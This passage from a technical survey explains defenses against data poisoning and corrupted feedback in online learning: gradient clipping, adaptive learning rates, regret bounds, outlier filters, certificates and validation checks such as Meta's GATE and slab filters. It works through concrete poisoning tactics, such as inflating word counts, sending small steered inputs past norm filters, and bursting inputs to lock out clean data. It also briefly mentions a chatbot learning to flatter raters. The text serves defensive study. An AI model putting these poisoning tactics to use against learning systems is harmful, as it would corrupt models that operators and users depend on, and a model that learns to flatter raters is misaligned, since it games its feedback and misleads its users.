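Limiting the size of each update does not stop corruption that consists of many small errors, such as scores slightly inflated by flattery. Some evidence also suggests that attackers do better when they spread their data out. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the same number of poisoned examples had less effect when packed densely into a few batches than when spread over more. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. A limit on the size of each update does not reduce the number of updates.

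The effect of clipping also depends on whether the learner clips gradients before or after averaging them. Suppose a batch has 32 examples, 31 with gradients of size 1 and one with a gradient of size 1,000. If the learner averages the gradients and then clips the result, the update has a safe size but points almost exactly in the outlier's direction. If it clips each gradient to size 1 before averaging, the outlier's gradient counts no more than any of the other 31.

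### Turning an adaptive rate against the learner

Many training methods set the learning rate automatically from the gradients they have seen. AdaGrad, a widely used method, lowers the rate as the squared gradients accumulate. Van Erven and colleagues give a simple version of such a rule:

η = W/√(2 × sum of all squared gradient sizes so far)

Here W is the width of the region in which the weights may lie. The rule suits ordinary data because it takes smaller steps when gradients are large. But the sum never falls, so one extreme input reduces the learning rate for all later inputs.

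Suppose a learner has seen 10,000 gradients of size 1, so the sum of squared gradients is 10,000 and the learning rate is W/141. One gradient of size 1,000 then adds a million to the sum and cuts the rate to W/1,421, about a tenth of what it was. The same input can move the weights by up to 0.70W, so the learner may end up far from where it should be, with about a tenth of its former rate to recover. It would take another 323,000 ordinary inputs for the rate to reach even half of what it would have been without the outlier.

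An attacker needs some way to produce a gradient that large. In the spam filter that only records whether a word occurs, the gradient for each word can never exceed 1, so this attack wouldn't work. If the filter counts words instead, an email that repeats "prize" a thousand times could produce a large enough gradient. AdaGrad normally keeps a separate sum for each weight, so the attack would mainly slow what the filter learns about "prize", which may be all the spammer wants. Accuracy might not fall until later, when the word's meaning changed and the filter failed to adapt.

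AdamW keeps a running average of squared gradients instead of a permanent sum, so its effective learning rate recovers after an outlier. If each update keeps 99.9% of the old average, the outlier in this example cuts the effective rate for the affected weights about 32-fold. The slowdown shrinks to twofold after about 5,800 updates. An attacker would have to send another outlier every few thousand updates to keep the learner slow.

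Van Erven and colleagues skip inputs with extreme gradients, so that these change neither the weights nor the sum of squared gradients. Their method needs an upper limit on the number of outliers, and it can discard genuine inputs that happen to be extreme. Clipping also works if the learner clips the gradient before adding it to the sum. With a limit of 10, the outlier adds 100 to the sum instead of a million, and the learning rate falls by only about 0.5%. If the learner clips only the final update and still adds the original gradient to the sum, the outlier lowers the learning rate as much as it would without clipping.

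## Guarantees when the amount of corruption is limited

A mathematical guarantee covers every attack within a stated corruption budget, including attacks that researchers have not thought of and so cannot test in experiments. Most such guarantees are upper bounds on regret.

Hazan's theorems bound regret on the losses as they arrived, including those from false labels. Researchers who study corrupted feedback calculate regret from the true losses, although the learner sees altered ones. Their regret bounds have two parts, one for learning from clean data and one for the corruption. In the best possible bound, the second part usually grows in proportion to the corruption and doesn't depend on the length of the stream.

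### Choosing among options

*Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (Amir, Attias and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that divides weight among N options in each round. For example, an operator might have ten ready-made spam filters and want to learn from users' reports which one to rely on. Each option has a loss between 0 and 1 in every round. The true losses come from a fixed probability distribution, and Δ is the gap between the average losses of the best option and the second best. If the best filter gets 5% of emails wrong and the next best gets 15% wrong, Δ is 0.1.

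The adversary sees the true losses and the learner's past choices, then alters the losses that the learner will see. The budget C limits the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change to any option's loss. The learner knows neither C nor Δ.

The learner uses multiplicative weights, a standard method that trusts each option in proportion to

exp(−η(t) × the option's total loss so far)

With the falling rate η(t) = √(log(N)/t), Amir and colleagues prove that the expected regret is of order

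log(N)/Δ + C

The first term is the loss incurred while finding the best option from clean data. With Δ = 0.1, it is about 23 for ten filters and 69 for a thousand, so a hundredfold increase in options only triples it. Neither term grows with the number of rounds, so an adversary with a fixed budget can delay the learner but can't permanently keep it from the best option.

No method can avoid an extra loss of order C. Suppose one of two options always has loss 0 and the other always has loss 1, and the adversary reports 0 for both during the first C rounds. The learner can only guess in those rounds, so it loses C/2 on average before it receives any useful feedback.

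The proof starts from a bound on the regret of multiplicative weights that holds for any losses, including corrupted ones. Converting from corrupted to true losses adds at most 2C. Part of the resulting bound shrinks as the learner concentrates on the best option, and Amir and colleagues show that this part is at most 15/16 of the regret. They subtract that fraction of the regret from both sides, which leaves a bound that does not depend on the number of rounds.

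That subtraction multiplies everything else by 16. With the constants from the proof, the limit is 1,744 log(N)/Δ + 32C, or about 15,000 for two options with Δ = 0.1 and C = 100. A learner that always chose the worse option would need more than 150,000 rounds to lose that much. The theorem is useful for showing how damage grows with corruption, but it predicts the damage in a particular case poorly. An operator who knows Δ can use a constant rate of Δ/2, which lowers the limit to 4 log(N)/Δ + 4C, or about 430 in the same case.

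### Today's rate or the rate of the day

The formula above applies today's learning rate to an option's whole past loss. This "running-total" method belongs to a family called Follow the Regularized Leader. A close relative, from the family called Online Mirror Descent, fixes each loss at the rate of its own day:

exp(−(η(1) × loss in round 1 + η(2) × loss in round 2 + …))

At a constant rate, this "stepwise" method is identical to the running-total method, because multiplying a sum by η is the same as multiplying each term by η. When the rate falls, the stepwise method permanently gives early losses more weight than later ones.

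Suppose there are two options with Δ = 0.1, and corrupted feedback makes the worse one look better by 1 in each of the first 100 rounds. In every later round, the feedback is clean and the better option scores exactly 0.1 higher.

In the running-total method, the better option is 100 behind when the corruption ends. It regains 0.1 per round, so it catches up after 1,000 clean rounds. Until then, the method relies on the worse option and loses 0.1 per round, or about 100 in total.

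In the stepwise method, each round counts in proportion to 1/√t. The corrupted rounds contribute 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√100, which is about 18.6. A clean round contributes only 0.1/√t in the other direction, which is less than 0.01 from the start and keeps shrinking. The better option needs about 10,500 clean rounds to draw level, at a cost of about 1,050. (The common shortcut of replacing the sum with 2√t gives 12,000 rounds and a cost of 1,200.)

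The learner doesn't switch abruptly when the two options are tied, so the table also gives the total regret calculated from the method's actual probabilities.

| | Running total | Stepwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean rounds until the options draw level | 1,000 | about 10,500 |
| Cost of relying on the worse option until then | 100 | about 1,050 |
| Total regret over the whole stream | about 130 | about 1,070 |
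| Total regret with no corruption | about 24 | about 7 |

For other values, the running-total method needs about C/Δ rounds to recover, and each round adds Δ to the regret, for a total of about C. The stepwise method needs about C/Δ² rounds, so its total is about C/Δ. Amir and colleagues prove that the stepwise method's regret is at least of that order in such cases, unless Δ is extremely small or the learner knows useful limits on C and Δ in advance.

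In the simulations, with gaps from 0.05 to 0.4, the stepwise method did better on clean data but much worse when the early rounds were corrupted. The bottom row of the table shows the same pattern. The stepwise method commits sooner, which helps as long as the early feedback is uncorrupted. An operator who compared the two methods only on clean data would therefore choose the one more vulnerable to corruption.

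Online gradient descent is also stepwise, since each gradient updates the weights once, at the learning rate in effect at the time. Amir and colleagues' comparison covers only choosing among options, but it is consistent with Wang and Chaudhuri's finding that early corruption did the most damage when the learning rate fell quickly.

The guarantee assumes that the same option stays best. If the two options swap places after 10,000 clean rounds, with the same gap of 0.1, the new best option needs another 10,000 rounds to catch up in the running-total method and about 30,000 in the stepwise one.

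### Skipping the largest gradients

A model with adjustable weights doesn't choose from a list, and one corrupted gradient may be enormous. Van Erven and colleagues allow up to k outliers of any size, anywhere in the stream, and count regret only on the other inputs. Their filter keeps a list of the k + 1 largest gradient sizes seen so far, which starts as k + 1 zeros. For each new gradient, it works as follows:

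1. If the gradient is larger than the smallest entry on the list, its size replaces that entry.
2. If the gradient is more than twice the smallest entry on the updated list, the learner skips the input.
3. Otherwise, the learner updates as usual.

With k = 2, a short stream might go like this:

| Gradient size | List afterwards | Twice the smallest entry | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0, 0, 1.0 | 0 | Skip |
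| 0.8 | 0, 0.8, 1.0 | 0 | Skip |
| 1.2 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 1.6 | Update |
| 50 | 1.0, 1.2, 50 | 2.0 | Skip |
| 0.9 | 1.0, 1.2, 50 | 2.0 | Update |
| 60 | 1.2, 50, 60 | 2.4 | Skip |
| 1.1 | 1.2, 50, 60 | 2.4 | Update |
| 70 | 50, 60, 70 | 100 | Update |

The filter discards the first two honest inputs and then blocks two outliers. The third outlier gets through because the filter assumes at most k outliers, and k is set to 2. The operator therefore has to set k at least as high as the number of outliers. The filter tests gradients, not raw inputs, so it accepts an odd-looking email that would barely change the weights.

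The filter works because a list of k + 1 entries must include an honest gradient if there are at most k outliers. The smallest entry therefore can't exceed G, the size of the largest honest gradient, and the learner never uses a gradient larger than 2G. An outlier smaller than 2G may still get through, but its effect is limited.

The factor of two limits how many honest inputs the filter throws away. Each skipped gradient goes on the list, so after k + 1 skips the smallest entry has at least doubled. The filter can skip at most k + 1 honest gradients with sizes between G/2 and G, another k + 1 between G/4 and G/2, and so on. The sizes of all the skipped honest gradients add up to at most 2G(k + 1), however long the stream is.

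For online gradient descent with a suitable falling rate, van Erven and colleagues prove that regret on the honest inputs is at most

2DG(√T + 2k + √k + 2)

where T is the number of inputs and D is the width of the allowed region. For a million inputs, the limit is about 2,000DG with no outliers, 6,100DG with 1,000 outliers and 42,000DG with 10,000. The √T term is there even when the data is clean, so about √T outliers raise the limit only by a constant factor. In that sense they are tolerable. But √T is a shrinking share of the stream: 0.1% of a million inputs, and only 0.01% of a hundred million.

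A better filter couldn't remove the regret proportional to k. Suppose a model has a single weight, and each of the first k inputs pulls it left or right at random, always with the same force. The left pulls may all be honest and the right pulls all false, or the reverse, and the learner can't tell which. Measuring the size of the gradients doesn't help, because the false ones are the same size as the honest ones. Van Erven and colleagues prove that any method has an average regret of at least DGk/4 in this case.

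The tolerance is much lower for strongly convex losses, which allow the learning rate to decay faster, as 1/t. Regret on clean data then grows only with log T, so about log T outliers, or roughly 14 in a million inputs, can add as much regret as the clean data.

Even uncorrupted data can break the guarantee for the 1/t schedule. *Contaminated Online Convex Optimization* (Kamijima and Ito, 2024) considers streams in which k of the losses lack the expected curvature, for instance because a batch has too little variety to determine all the weights. It proves that every method has regret of at least order log T + √k in the worst case, and that some existing methods come close to this bound. Gradient descent with a 1/t schedule can have regret of order log T + k. With k = 10,000, the second term is 10,000 for gradient descent, compared with 100 in the lower bound, ignoring constants.

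The 1/t schedule does badly here because it becomes too slow to correct a mistake. Between the 500,000th and the millionth input, its learning rates add up to only 0.69. Larger gradients partly compensate if the loss is steeper further from the best weights, but a loss without curvature has the same slope everywhere, so the weights barely move.

### Weights without a cap

The width D appears in van Erven and colleagues' limits because the allowed region stops corrupted gradients from sending the weights arbitrarily far away. Ordinary logistic regression usually has no such region. In *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, Zhang and Cutkosky (2025) tested a learner without one. It had a single weight to set, with a best value of 1, and was designed to reach distant targets quickly by letting that weight grow exponentially. When they reversed its gradients in 20 of 400 rounds (300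 to 319), the weight moved exponentially far in the wrong direction.

Their remedy is to clip each gradient to size G and add a penalty on large weights. The penalty is in proportion to k and G, so it offsets the most that the corrupted gradients could contribute. Regret is then of order

‖u‖G(√T + k)

up to logarithmic factors, where ‖u‖ is the size of the best fixed weights. The size of the target thus replaces the width of the region, and about √T corruptions are tolerable again. Zhang and Cutkosky also prove that no method can improve on this order.

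In this result, the corruption budget k can be either the number of altered gradients or the total size of the changes divided by G. The second definition gives a far better guarantee when errors are small but widespread. If a fault shifts each of a million gradients by 0.001G, the changes total 1,000G, so k is 1,000 instead of a million.

The learner needs k and G in advance. If only k is known, it can instead start with a low clipping threshold and double it only after more than k gradients exceed it, since those gradients can't all be badly corrupted. This adds a term of order (‖u‖² + G²)k to the regret bound, and Zhang and Cutkosky leave open whether a better method could avoid it.

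### Certificates against an attacker who adapts

A regret bound covers a whole class of problems, often with loose constants, while a certificate is a limit that an operator calculates for one learner and one kind of data. Bose and colleagues find this limit without simulating attacks. In their setting, each input has probability ε of coming from an attacker, who sees the model first.

Instead, they choose a function λ that gives every possible setting of the weights a number. In the long run, the average change in λ per step is zero, since the weights settle into a stable pattern of variation. The average damage is therefore the same as the average of the damage plus the change in λ, which can't exceed its largest possible value:

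largest value of [damage(θ) + expected λ(next θ) − λ(θ)]

The maximum is over all weights θ and all inputs that the attacker may send. Any λ gives a valid limit, and a well-chosen λ gives a tight one.

For the average-tracking learner, for example, suppose honest inputs centre on 0, the attacker can send any value x up to a maximum M, and the damage is the estimate θ. The expected next estimate is θ + η(εx − θ), so if λ(θ) = θ/η, the expected change in λ is εx − θ. Adding the damage θ gives εx, which is at most εM and again does not depend on the learning rate. This limit equals the offset that steady contamination produced earlier, but it holds for every attack strategy, including those that respond to the model at each step.

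Bose and colleagues then choose the learner's settings to minimise

loss on clean data + κ × certificate

averaged over a collection of similar tasks, where κ sets how much the operator is willing to pay for protection. ServiceNow's *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, a post from the research group, describes a test on 50 artificial datasets. The researchers tuned the defence on ten of them, and it estimated the averages of poisoned data much more accurately than an undefended learner did.

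This kind of certificate limits only the long-run average, so an attacker could still cause much worse results at a particular moment. It is also hard to calculate for large models, because it requires finding a maximum over every possible setting of the weights. Bose and colleagues state the theorem for any online learner, but they worked out usable limits only for estimating averages and for linear classifiers.

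### Data that arrives in blocks

Hu and Duan (2026) present a theory of models that learn from successive blocks of data. They classify attacks by how often they occur, how large each one is, and whether they push in a consistent direction. In the table, "few" means a number that doesn't grow with the stream, and an attack is limited if its size grows more slowly than the number of blocks.

| Blocks attacked | Size of each attack | Consistent direction? | Guarantee |
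| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed share | Limited | Yes | None possible in general |
| A fixed share | Unlimited | Yes or no | None possible in general |
| Few | Unlimited | Yes or no | Error goes to zero |
| A fixed share | Limited | No | Error goes to zero |

The proof for the top row needs only a model with one weight. After each block, the learner keeps a share c of its old weight and takes the rest from the new data. The attacker adds the same amount to every block. If the learner keeps updating, its starting error fades, but its weight ends up off by exactly the amount the attacker added. If it slows down enough to resist the attack, part of its starting error stays forever. This holds for any sequence of values of c, so no learning-rate schedule can prevent the error. But the attacker in this proof corrupts every block, so the proof doesn't show how much damage an attacker could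 do by corrupting 5% of them.

For a few attacks of unlimited size, Hu and Duan's test for suspicious updates combines the last two updates so that the model's earlier state cancels out. In the average-tracking learner, the calculation is short. Subtracting c times the previous update from the latest one leaves

(1 − c) × (latest block's average − previous block's average)

Old damage to the model no longer appears in the result. If the score is unusually high, either block could be the bad one, so the system discards both updates and returns to the version before them.

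For linear models with corrupted labels, Hu and Duan prove that the final error is of order K²/T when K of the T blocks are corrupted. An attack can go undetected if it stays below the test's alarm threshold. That threshold has to grow with √T to keep false alarms rare over a long stream, but each block has only about 1/T of the influence on the final model. K undetected attacks therefore shift the model by about K/√T, and squaring this gives K²/T. For this error to shrink as T grows, K must grow more slowly than √T. This limit is close to the number of outliers that van Erven and colleagues' filter tolerates. Hu and Duan note that the error can still shrink with more corrupted blocks if extreme noise is rare.

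The experiments used two image tasks, each divided into 100 blocks, 10 of which were corrupted at random. The test detected every attack. On the task with a pretrained network, accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model. It also remained fairly stable without the defence, so accuracy alone gave little warning of an attack. The theorem adds little to this result, because K²/T is 1 with 10 corrupted blocks (K) out of 100 (T).

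Random placement also left most of the corrupted blocks isolated. In the one-number formula above, two consecutive blocks with the same shift give a score of zero, so a run of identical attacks would stand out only at its start and end. This is a deduction from the simplified case, and Hu and Duan's experiments don't test it.

### A fixed share of bad data, and deep networks

If corrupted inputs make up a fixed share ε of the stream, C and k grow in proportion to its length, and most of the limits above no longer guarantee that average regret will fall to zero. Van Erven and colleagues explain why this is unavoidable for some problems. Suppose 5% of inputs pull a weight to the left, 5% pull it to the right, and the rest are neutral. Either group of 5% could be the corrupted one, and the correct weight is different in the two cases. More data of the same kind would not reveal which group is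 corrupted, so every learner has an error proportional to ε in at least one of the cases.

A learner that chooses among a few options may do better, because small errors needn't change the choice. In the two-option example, suppose that a share ε of all rounds favours the worse option by 1 and the remaining rounds favour the better one by 0.1. On average, the better option still looks better as long as

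0.1 × (1 − ε) > ε

which is true for any ε below about 9%. With 5% contamination, the running-total method settles on the better option, and its total regret stays limited. With 10%, it settles on the worse option and loses 0.1 in every round from then on. The bound of order log(N)/Δ + C is therefore too pessimistic about light, evenly spread contamination of this kind.

Van Erven and colleagues also found an exception for outliers defined by the size of their gradients. If the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, and the outliers are those with the largest 5% of gradients, a filter can estimate the cut-off from past gradients and skip everything near or above it. Average regret on the remaining inputs then goes to zero even though the outliers never stop. This suits a sensor that sometimes gives wild readings, but it doesn't cover an attacker who sends false labels with gradients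 of ordinary size.

Nearly all of these proofs assume convex losses or linear models, so most don't apply to deep networks. With a convex loss, every local minimum is a global minimum, so clean gradients keep leading back towards the best weights. A burst of corrupted data can push a neural network into a region from which ordinary training doesn't return, and limiting the size of the burst doesn't by itself prevent this. Regret also doesn't measure the loss of skills that the data stream no longer tests.

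Hu and Duan argue that some very wide networks behave almost like linear models during training, because their weights barely move. The only fully trained network they test is a small image classifier, and they leave large networks and replay to later work. An operator can get closer to the conditions of the proofs by freezing a pretrained network and updating only a final linear layer online. If the loss is convex, the regret bounds then apply to that layer, but they do not protect against errors already in the frozen part.

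## Checking inputs before the model learns from them

A validation filter tests each input and blocks the model from learning from those that fail. If the filter can identify the corrupted inputs, it removes their effect, whether they arrive steadily or in bursts, without slowing learning from the rest. A lower learning rate, by contrast, weakens every update. The sources of corruption a filter can catch depend on what it inspects.

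| What the check inspects | What it can catch | What gets past it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Format and range | Pipeline faults that leave missing, mistyped or impossible values | False reports and sincere feedback, which have the correct format |
| Distance from known data | Pipeline faults that shift a whole feature; crude misuse or poisoning | Poisoning that imitates normal data |
| Agreement with the current model | Swapped labels; false reports about clear cases | False reports about borderline cases; feedback that flatters the model |
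| Effect of a trial update on a trusted set | Corruption from any source, if it harms something the set measures | Harm that the set doesn't measure |

### Format and range

The simplest check compares each input with a schema, a list of the features an input should have, with the type and permitted values of each. A schema might require a date in every record and forbid negative ages. Google's open-source tool TensorFlow Data Validation reports where new data departs from the schema. Developers then either fix the data or, if the change is legitimate, update the schema (TensorFlow, 2018). According to *Data validation for machine learning*, hundreds of product teams used Google's internal validation system, which checked several petabytes of data a day.

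A schema check can't detect a false spam report, because the report contains a real email and a permitted label. It can also miss a pipeline fault that produces plausible values, such as when serving software treats a postal code as a cost.

### A production system at Meta

*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz et al., 2023) describes a system that Meta built after schema checks proved "necessary but not sufficient". Meta retrains many models every few hours or days on the newest data, which may have tens of thousands of features. Each new version must pass a test on a sample held back from that data. But a bug that corrupts the training data usually corrupts the sample too, so a bad model can pass.

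Fixing a bug often takes longer than the interval between training rounds, and the damage can outlast the bug. In one of the paper's examples, a new release of the Facebook app has no sound, and the model that ranks the news feed retrains on the resulting data. When engineers restore the sound, the model's performance drops again because it has adapted to users without sound.

Meta first alerted engineers when the share of non-missing values in a feature fell by more than 30%. The alerts were wrong so often that engineers silenced them. Some tried to tune the threshold by hand, but they eventually abandoned the method. The number of features makes false alarms hard to avoid. If a system tests 20,000 features separately and flags any that is more than three standard deviations from its usual value, it will flag about 54 on a day when nothing is wrong, assuming a normal distribution.

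Meta's replacement, called GATE, works in four steps:

1. It calculates six statistics for each feature each day. These include the mean, the share of values present and a measure of how far the distribution has moved since the day before.
2. It expresses each statistic as a number of standard deviations from its recent average.
3. It groups features that tend to change together and averages the results within each group.
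4. It compares the day's results with those of the most similar earlier days that had no known problem, and raises an alert if the difference is large.

When related features are grouped, a fault that affects fifty of them counts as one problem instead of fifty. Comparing individual days also lets the system account for weekends and shopping holidays, whose data can look faulty next to an ordinary weekday's.

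In a case study with Instagram data, GATE had on average 2.1 times the precision of an earlier method, where precision is the share of alerts that pointed to a real problem. This improvement is relative, so if the earlier precision was 20%, for example, more than half of GATE's alerts would still be false. Shankar and colleagues counted a day's data as corrupted only if a model retrained on it performed worse. A broken feature that the model hardly used therefore didn't count, which suits engineers who only want alerts they need to act on.

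GATE suits pipeline faults, which tend to affect a whole feature at once. A few hundred false reports about one sender, among a million emails, would hardly change any daily statistic. GATE also needs a full day of data, and an online learner would have trained on all of it before the check could run. An operator could apply the same method to shorter blocks and hold each one back until it passed, but the model would then be less up to date.

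### Distance from known data

*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) studies three filters that test each input separately. The filters defend a logistic regression classifier that learns by online gradient descent against an attacker who knows both the classifier and the filter.

The norm filter accepts an input x if its size, ‖x‖, is at most R. The other two also need a centroid for each class, which is the average of that class's examples in a clean starting set. Let μ be the centroid for the input's label and β the difference between the two centroids. The distance-to-centroid filter accepts an input if ‖x − μ‖ is at most τ. The slab filter accepts it if

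|β · (x − μ)| ≤ τ

where the dot means multiplying the two lists place by place and adding up. This measures distance only along the line that joins the two centroids and ignores variation in all other directions.

Suppose a spam filter counts the words "prize" and "invoice" in each email and subtracts each word's average count. The spam centroid is (1, −1) and the centroid for wanted mail is (−1, 1), so β = (2, −2). The norm and slab limits are both 3, and the centroid limit is 1.3. Users report four emails as spam.

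| Email reported as spam | Norm | Distance to centroid | Slab score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical spam (1, −1) | 1.4, accept | 0, accept | 0, accept |
| Typical wanted mail (−1, 1) | 1.4, accept | 2.8, reject | 8, reject |
| Long spam with many of both words (4, 2) | 4.5, reject | 4.2, reject | 0, accept |
| Average email (0, 0) | 0, accept | 1.4, reject | 4, reject |

The norm filter wrongly accepts the false report and wrongly rejects the long spam. The centroid filter correctly rejects the false report but also rejects the long spam. Only the slab filter classifies both correctly.

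#### Why the norm filter fails

Like the filter that skips the largest gradients, the norm filter tests only size, so it accepts small inputs that push the model in any direction. Suppose the attacker wants to move the weights from θ to a target θ*. They send an input that points straight at the target, x = γ(θ* − θ), with the label +1. Under the logistic loss, the update adds

ηx/(1 + exp(θ · x))

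to the weights. If x is small, the denominator is about 2, so the update closes a fraction ηγ/2 of the gap. The attacker repeats this from the new position, and each input closes about the same fraction of whatever gap remains.

The gap therefore shrinks geometrically, and the number of inputs needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. The norm filter limits γ to R divided by the starting gap. For small R, the attacker therefore needs about

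(2 × starting gap/(ηR)) × log(starting gap/final gap)

inputs, using the natural logarithm. With a starting gap of 2, R = 0.2 and η = 0.1, it takes about 460 inputs to reduce the gap to a tenth and 920 to reduce it to a hundredth. The number is proportional to 1/η because each step closes a fraction of the gap proportional to η. With η = 0.01, the attacker needs ten times as many inputs, but honest learning slows down too.

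A smaller R slows the attack in the same way but makes the filter reject more clean inputs. The calculation assumes an unbroken run of poisoned inputs. Clean inputs that arrive in between pull the weights back, and the result depends on which pull is stronger.

#### Why the slab filter can work

The slab filter can make some attacks impossible, however many inputs the attacker sends. In the spam example, β · μ is 4 for the spam centroid, so with a slab limit of 3, every accepted spam report has a β · x of at least 1. Accepted reports of wanted mail have a β · x of at most −1, and their negative label reverses their effect on the weights. Every accepted report therefore pushes the weights towards treating "prize" as a sign of spam and "invoice" as a sign of wanted mail, so an attacker can't use accepted reports to teach the model the opposite.

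This protection ends when the limit exceeds 4, because the filter then accepts the average email (0, 0) and small inputs in every direction around it, so the attack on the norm filter works again. The centroid filter has the same weakness if its limit exceeds 1.4, the distance from the centroid to (0, 0).

In this example, both filters can stop the attack, but they differ in how much clean data they reject. A handwritten 7 may be far from the average 7 because it is slanted or thick, even though it is clearly not a 1. A centroid limit wide enough to accept most 7s may also accept the average image of both digits, in which case it won't stop the attack. The slab filter is largely unaffected by slant and thickness unless they also distinguish the two digits. For the same reason, it doesn't protect against an attack at right angles to the line between the centroids, such as an attempt to change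 the weight of a word that is equally common in spam and wanted mail.

The same geometry applies if staff label every input and the attacker chooses only the inputs. If some correctly labelled emails push the weights in the attacker's direction, the attacker can collect those emails and send them. If none do, even in combination, the attack fails however many emails the attacker sends. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri proved this but did not test it, because they had no suitable way to label the attacker's inputs.

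A filter that accepts only large inputs can also slow an attack. In one example, a model has a single weight of 0.5, the attacker wants to move it to 1, and the learning rate is 1. A single input of 1.63 is enough. An attacker who can send only inputs of 10 needs at least 8 of them, and one who can send only inputs of 20 needs at least 551. This is because, under the logistic loss, a model changes very little when it already gives the right label a high probability, and larger inputs raise that probability.

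#### Results on real data

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri tested the filters on breast cancer records, film reviews, handwritten 1s and 7s, and pictures of bags and sandals. In the first tests, the poisoned inputs came at the end of the stream. For the digits, 100 poisoned inputs followed about 8,000 clean images. The attacker aimed to turn the model into the reverse of a good classifier.

The norm filter blocked attacks only when its limit was so low that it also rejected most of the clean data. The centroid filter's protection fell from strong to useless as its limit rose. The slab filter could block attacks while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean data, and it was weakest on the film reviews. With a much higher learning rate of 1, attackers got close to their target even under fairly strict limits, but they still failed at limits where, in theory, no attack can succeed at any learning rate.

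In other tests, the researchers poisoned a tenth of the stream and measured errors throughout the run. The best thresholds mostly kept 70% or 90% of examples. A stricter filter removes too much of the data the model needs to learn from, and a looser one accepts too much poisoned data. When a fifth of the stream was poisoned, the slab filter still kept the error rate low, but the error rate was high with the norm filter.

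Even a good filter may reject more clean inputs than corrupted ones. Suppose 10% of a stream is poison, and a filter rejects all of it along with 30% of the clean inputs. Those clean inputs make up 27% of the stream, so most of what the filter rejects is clean, and an operator can't treat a rejection as proof that a user is dishonest. The rejected clean inputs are also the unusual ones, so the filter may remove most of what the model could learn about a small group of users.

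### When poisoning is faster than learning

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri also constructed two artificial tasks in which the attacker adds one poisoned input for every ten clean ones but gets very different results.

In the first task, the model has one weight, which should be positive. Every clean input raises it, and every poisoned input lowers it. With a learning rate of 1, a poisoned input can lower a positive weight no further than −0.5, and a single clean input then makes it positive again. The attacker can therefore cause at most one error per poisoned input, which amounts to errors on about 10% of clean inputs. If the poison is spread evenly, it causes no errors after the start, because ten clean inputs raise the weight from 0 to 2.26 and one poisoned input then lowers it only to 1.36.

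In the second task, the model has 10,000 weights, all of which should be positive. Each clean input involves only one randomly chosen weight and raises it by about 0.5 if it was near zero. A poisoned input can lower 1,000 weights at once, each by at least 0.016 if it is positive. There is then a more than 99% probability that the model gets at least half of the first million clean inputs wrong.

The poisoned inputs in the second task are no larger than the clean ones, so a norm filter can't separate them. They do more damage because they affect more weights. On average, a given weight gets one clean input in every 10,000. In that time, the attacker sends 1,000 poisoned inputs and can lower each weight about 100 times, and about 32 reductions are enough to cancel a clean increase of 0.5.

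The share of poisoned inputs is the same in both tasks, so it doesn't explain the difference. Poisoning succeeds when it undoes what the model has learned faster than clean data restores it. A spam filter may therefore resist poisoning on common words, which appear in thousands of clean emails a day, but be vulnerable on rare ones, because a single poisoned email can contain hundreds of them.

### Agreement with the current model

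A filter can also use the model's own predictions. Collinge and colleagues, who proposed the pair of fast and slow classifiers, also tested a simpler rule. Before each update, the system checks the probability that the current model gives to the reported label and skips the update if it is below 0.1.

Collinge and colleagues tested the rule on an online classifier of handwritten digits, with an attack designed to make it confuse 6s and 9s. Poisoned images made up a tenth of the data during the attack. The attack raised the error rate between the two digits from 12% to 25% without the rule, but had no visible effect with it. The rule did no harm when there was no attack. The overall error rate changed much less because only two of the ten digits were involved, so they recommend a separate rejection test for each class.

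These results are preliminary, and the attacker in the test did not adapt to the rule. An attacker who knows the threshold can still shift the model's decision boundary by sending false reports about borderline cases. In the spam filter from the first section, the email containing "prize" and "invoice" had a 27% probability of being wanted mail, so the filter would accept a false report that the email was wanted. That report moves the weights by 73% of the maximum for one email. The rule would reject the same report about a clearer case, such as an email with a score of 3, because the model gives it only a 5% chance of being wanted.

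Suppose the correct value is 0, and the average-tracking learner uses η = 0.01 and rejects any input more than 0.2 from its current estimate. If the attacker always sends an input 0.2 above that estimate, the learner never rejects it.

If the attacker sends 5% of the inputs, evenly spread, the estimate settles at about 0.01. Without the rule, the attacker could send inputs of 1 and hold the estimate at 0.05. But if the attacker sends poisoned inputs in a burst, each one raises the estimate by 0.002, and after 101 of them it is 0.202. Clean inputs at 0 are now more than 0.2 away, so the learner rejects them all. It can't recover unless the operator intervenes, whereas a learner without the rule would halve the same error after 69 clean inputs.

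A filter that relies on the current model can therefore make a temporary error permanent. Collinge and colleagues assume that the model has reached a "relative stable state" before the rule takes effect, and they note that a high threshold would also slow adaptation to drift. The rule also helps little against sincere but misleading feedback, because a chatbot that has learned to flatter already predicts the ratings that reward flattery.

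### Trial updates and influence

The system can test an update before it reaches users. It copies the model, updates the copy on the new input, and measures the copy's loss on a trusted set. If the loss rises by more than a fixed amount, the system discards the copy. This can catch corruption from any source, but only if the trusted set covers what the corruption would damage.

The earlier false report marked an email with "prize" and "invoice" as wanted. If η is 0.1 and the trusted set contains one spam email with only "prize" and one wanted email with only "invoice", learning from the report lowers the average loss on the set from 0.338 to 0.331, so the system accepts it. If the set also contains a spam email with both words, the average loss rises from 0.330 to 0.339, and the system can reject the report.

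The limit on how much each input may raise the loss also has to be very small, because 10,000 updates that each raise it by 0.0001 can raise it by 1 in total. An operator can prevent this accumulation by also comparing the model with a fixed earlier version. Testing a whole batch takes less computation than testing each input and would probably catch the final step of Pang and colleagues' prepared attack, though not the preparation before it.

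Influence functions estimate an input's effect without running a trial update. For a model fitted to a dataset, the influence of one example is roughly the change in the weights if that example counted slightly more:

influence = −H⁻¹ × gradient of the loss on that example

The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. An example has more influence under the formula if it pushes the weights in a direction that the rest of the data hardly constrains.

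Seetharaman, Malaviya and colleagues (2021), in *Influence Based Defense Against Data Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning*, combine this estimate with the slab filter. An input first has to pass the slab test. If its influence is above the recent average, the system alters its features to reduce that influence and updates on the altered version rather than discarding the input. The method measures how much an input would move the weights but, unlike a trial update on a trusted set, doesn't test whether the move would be harmful.

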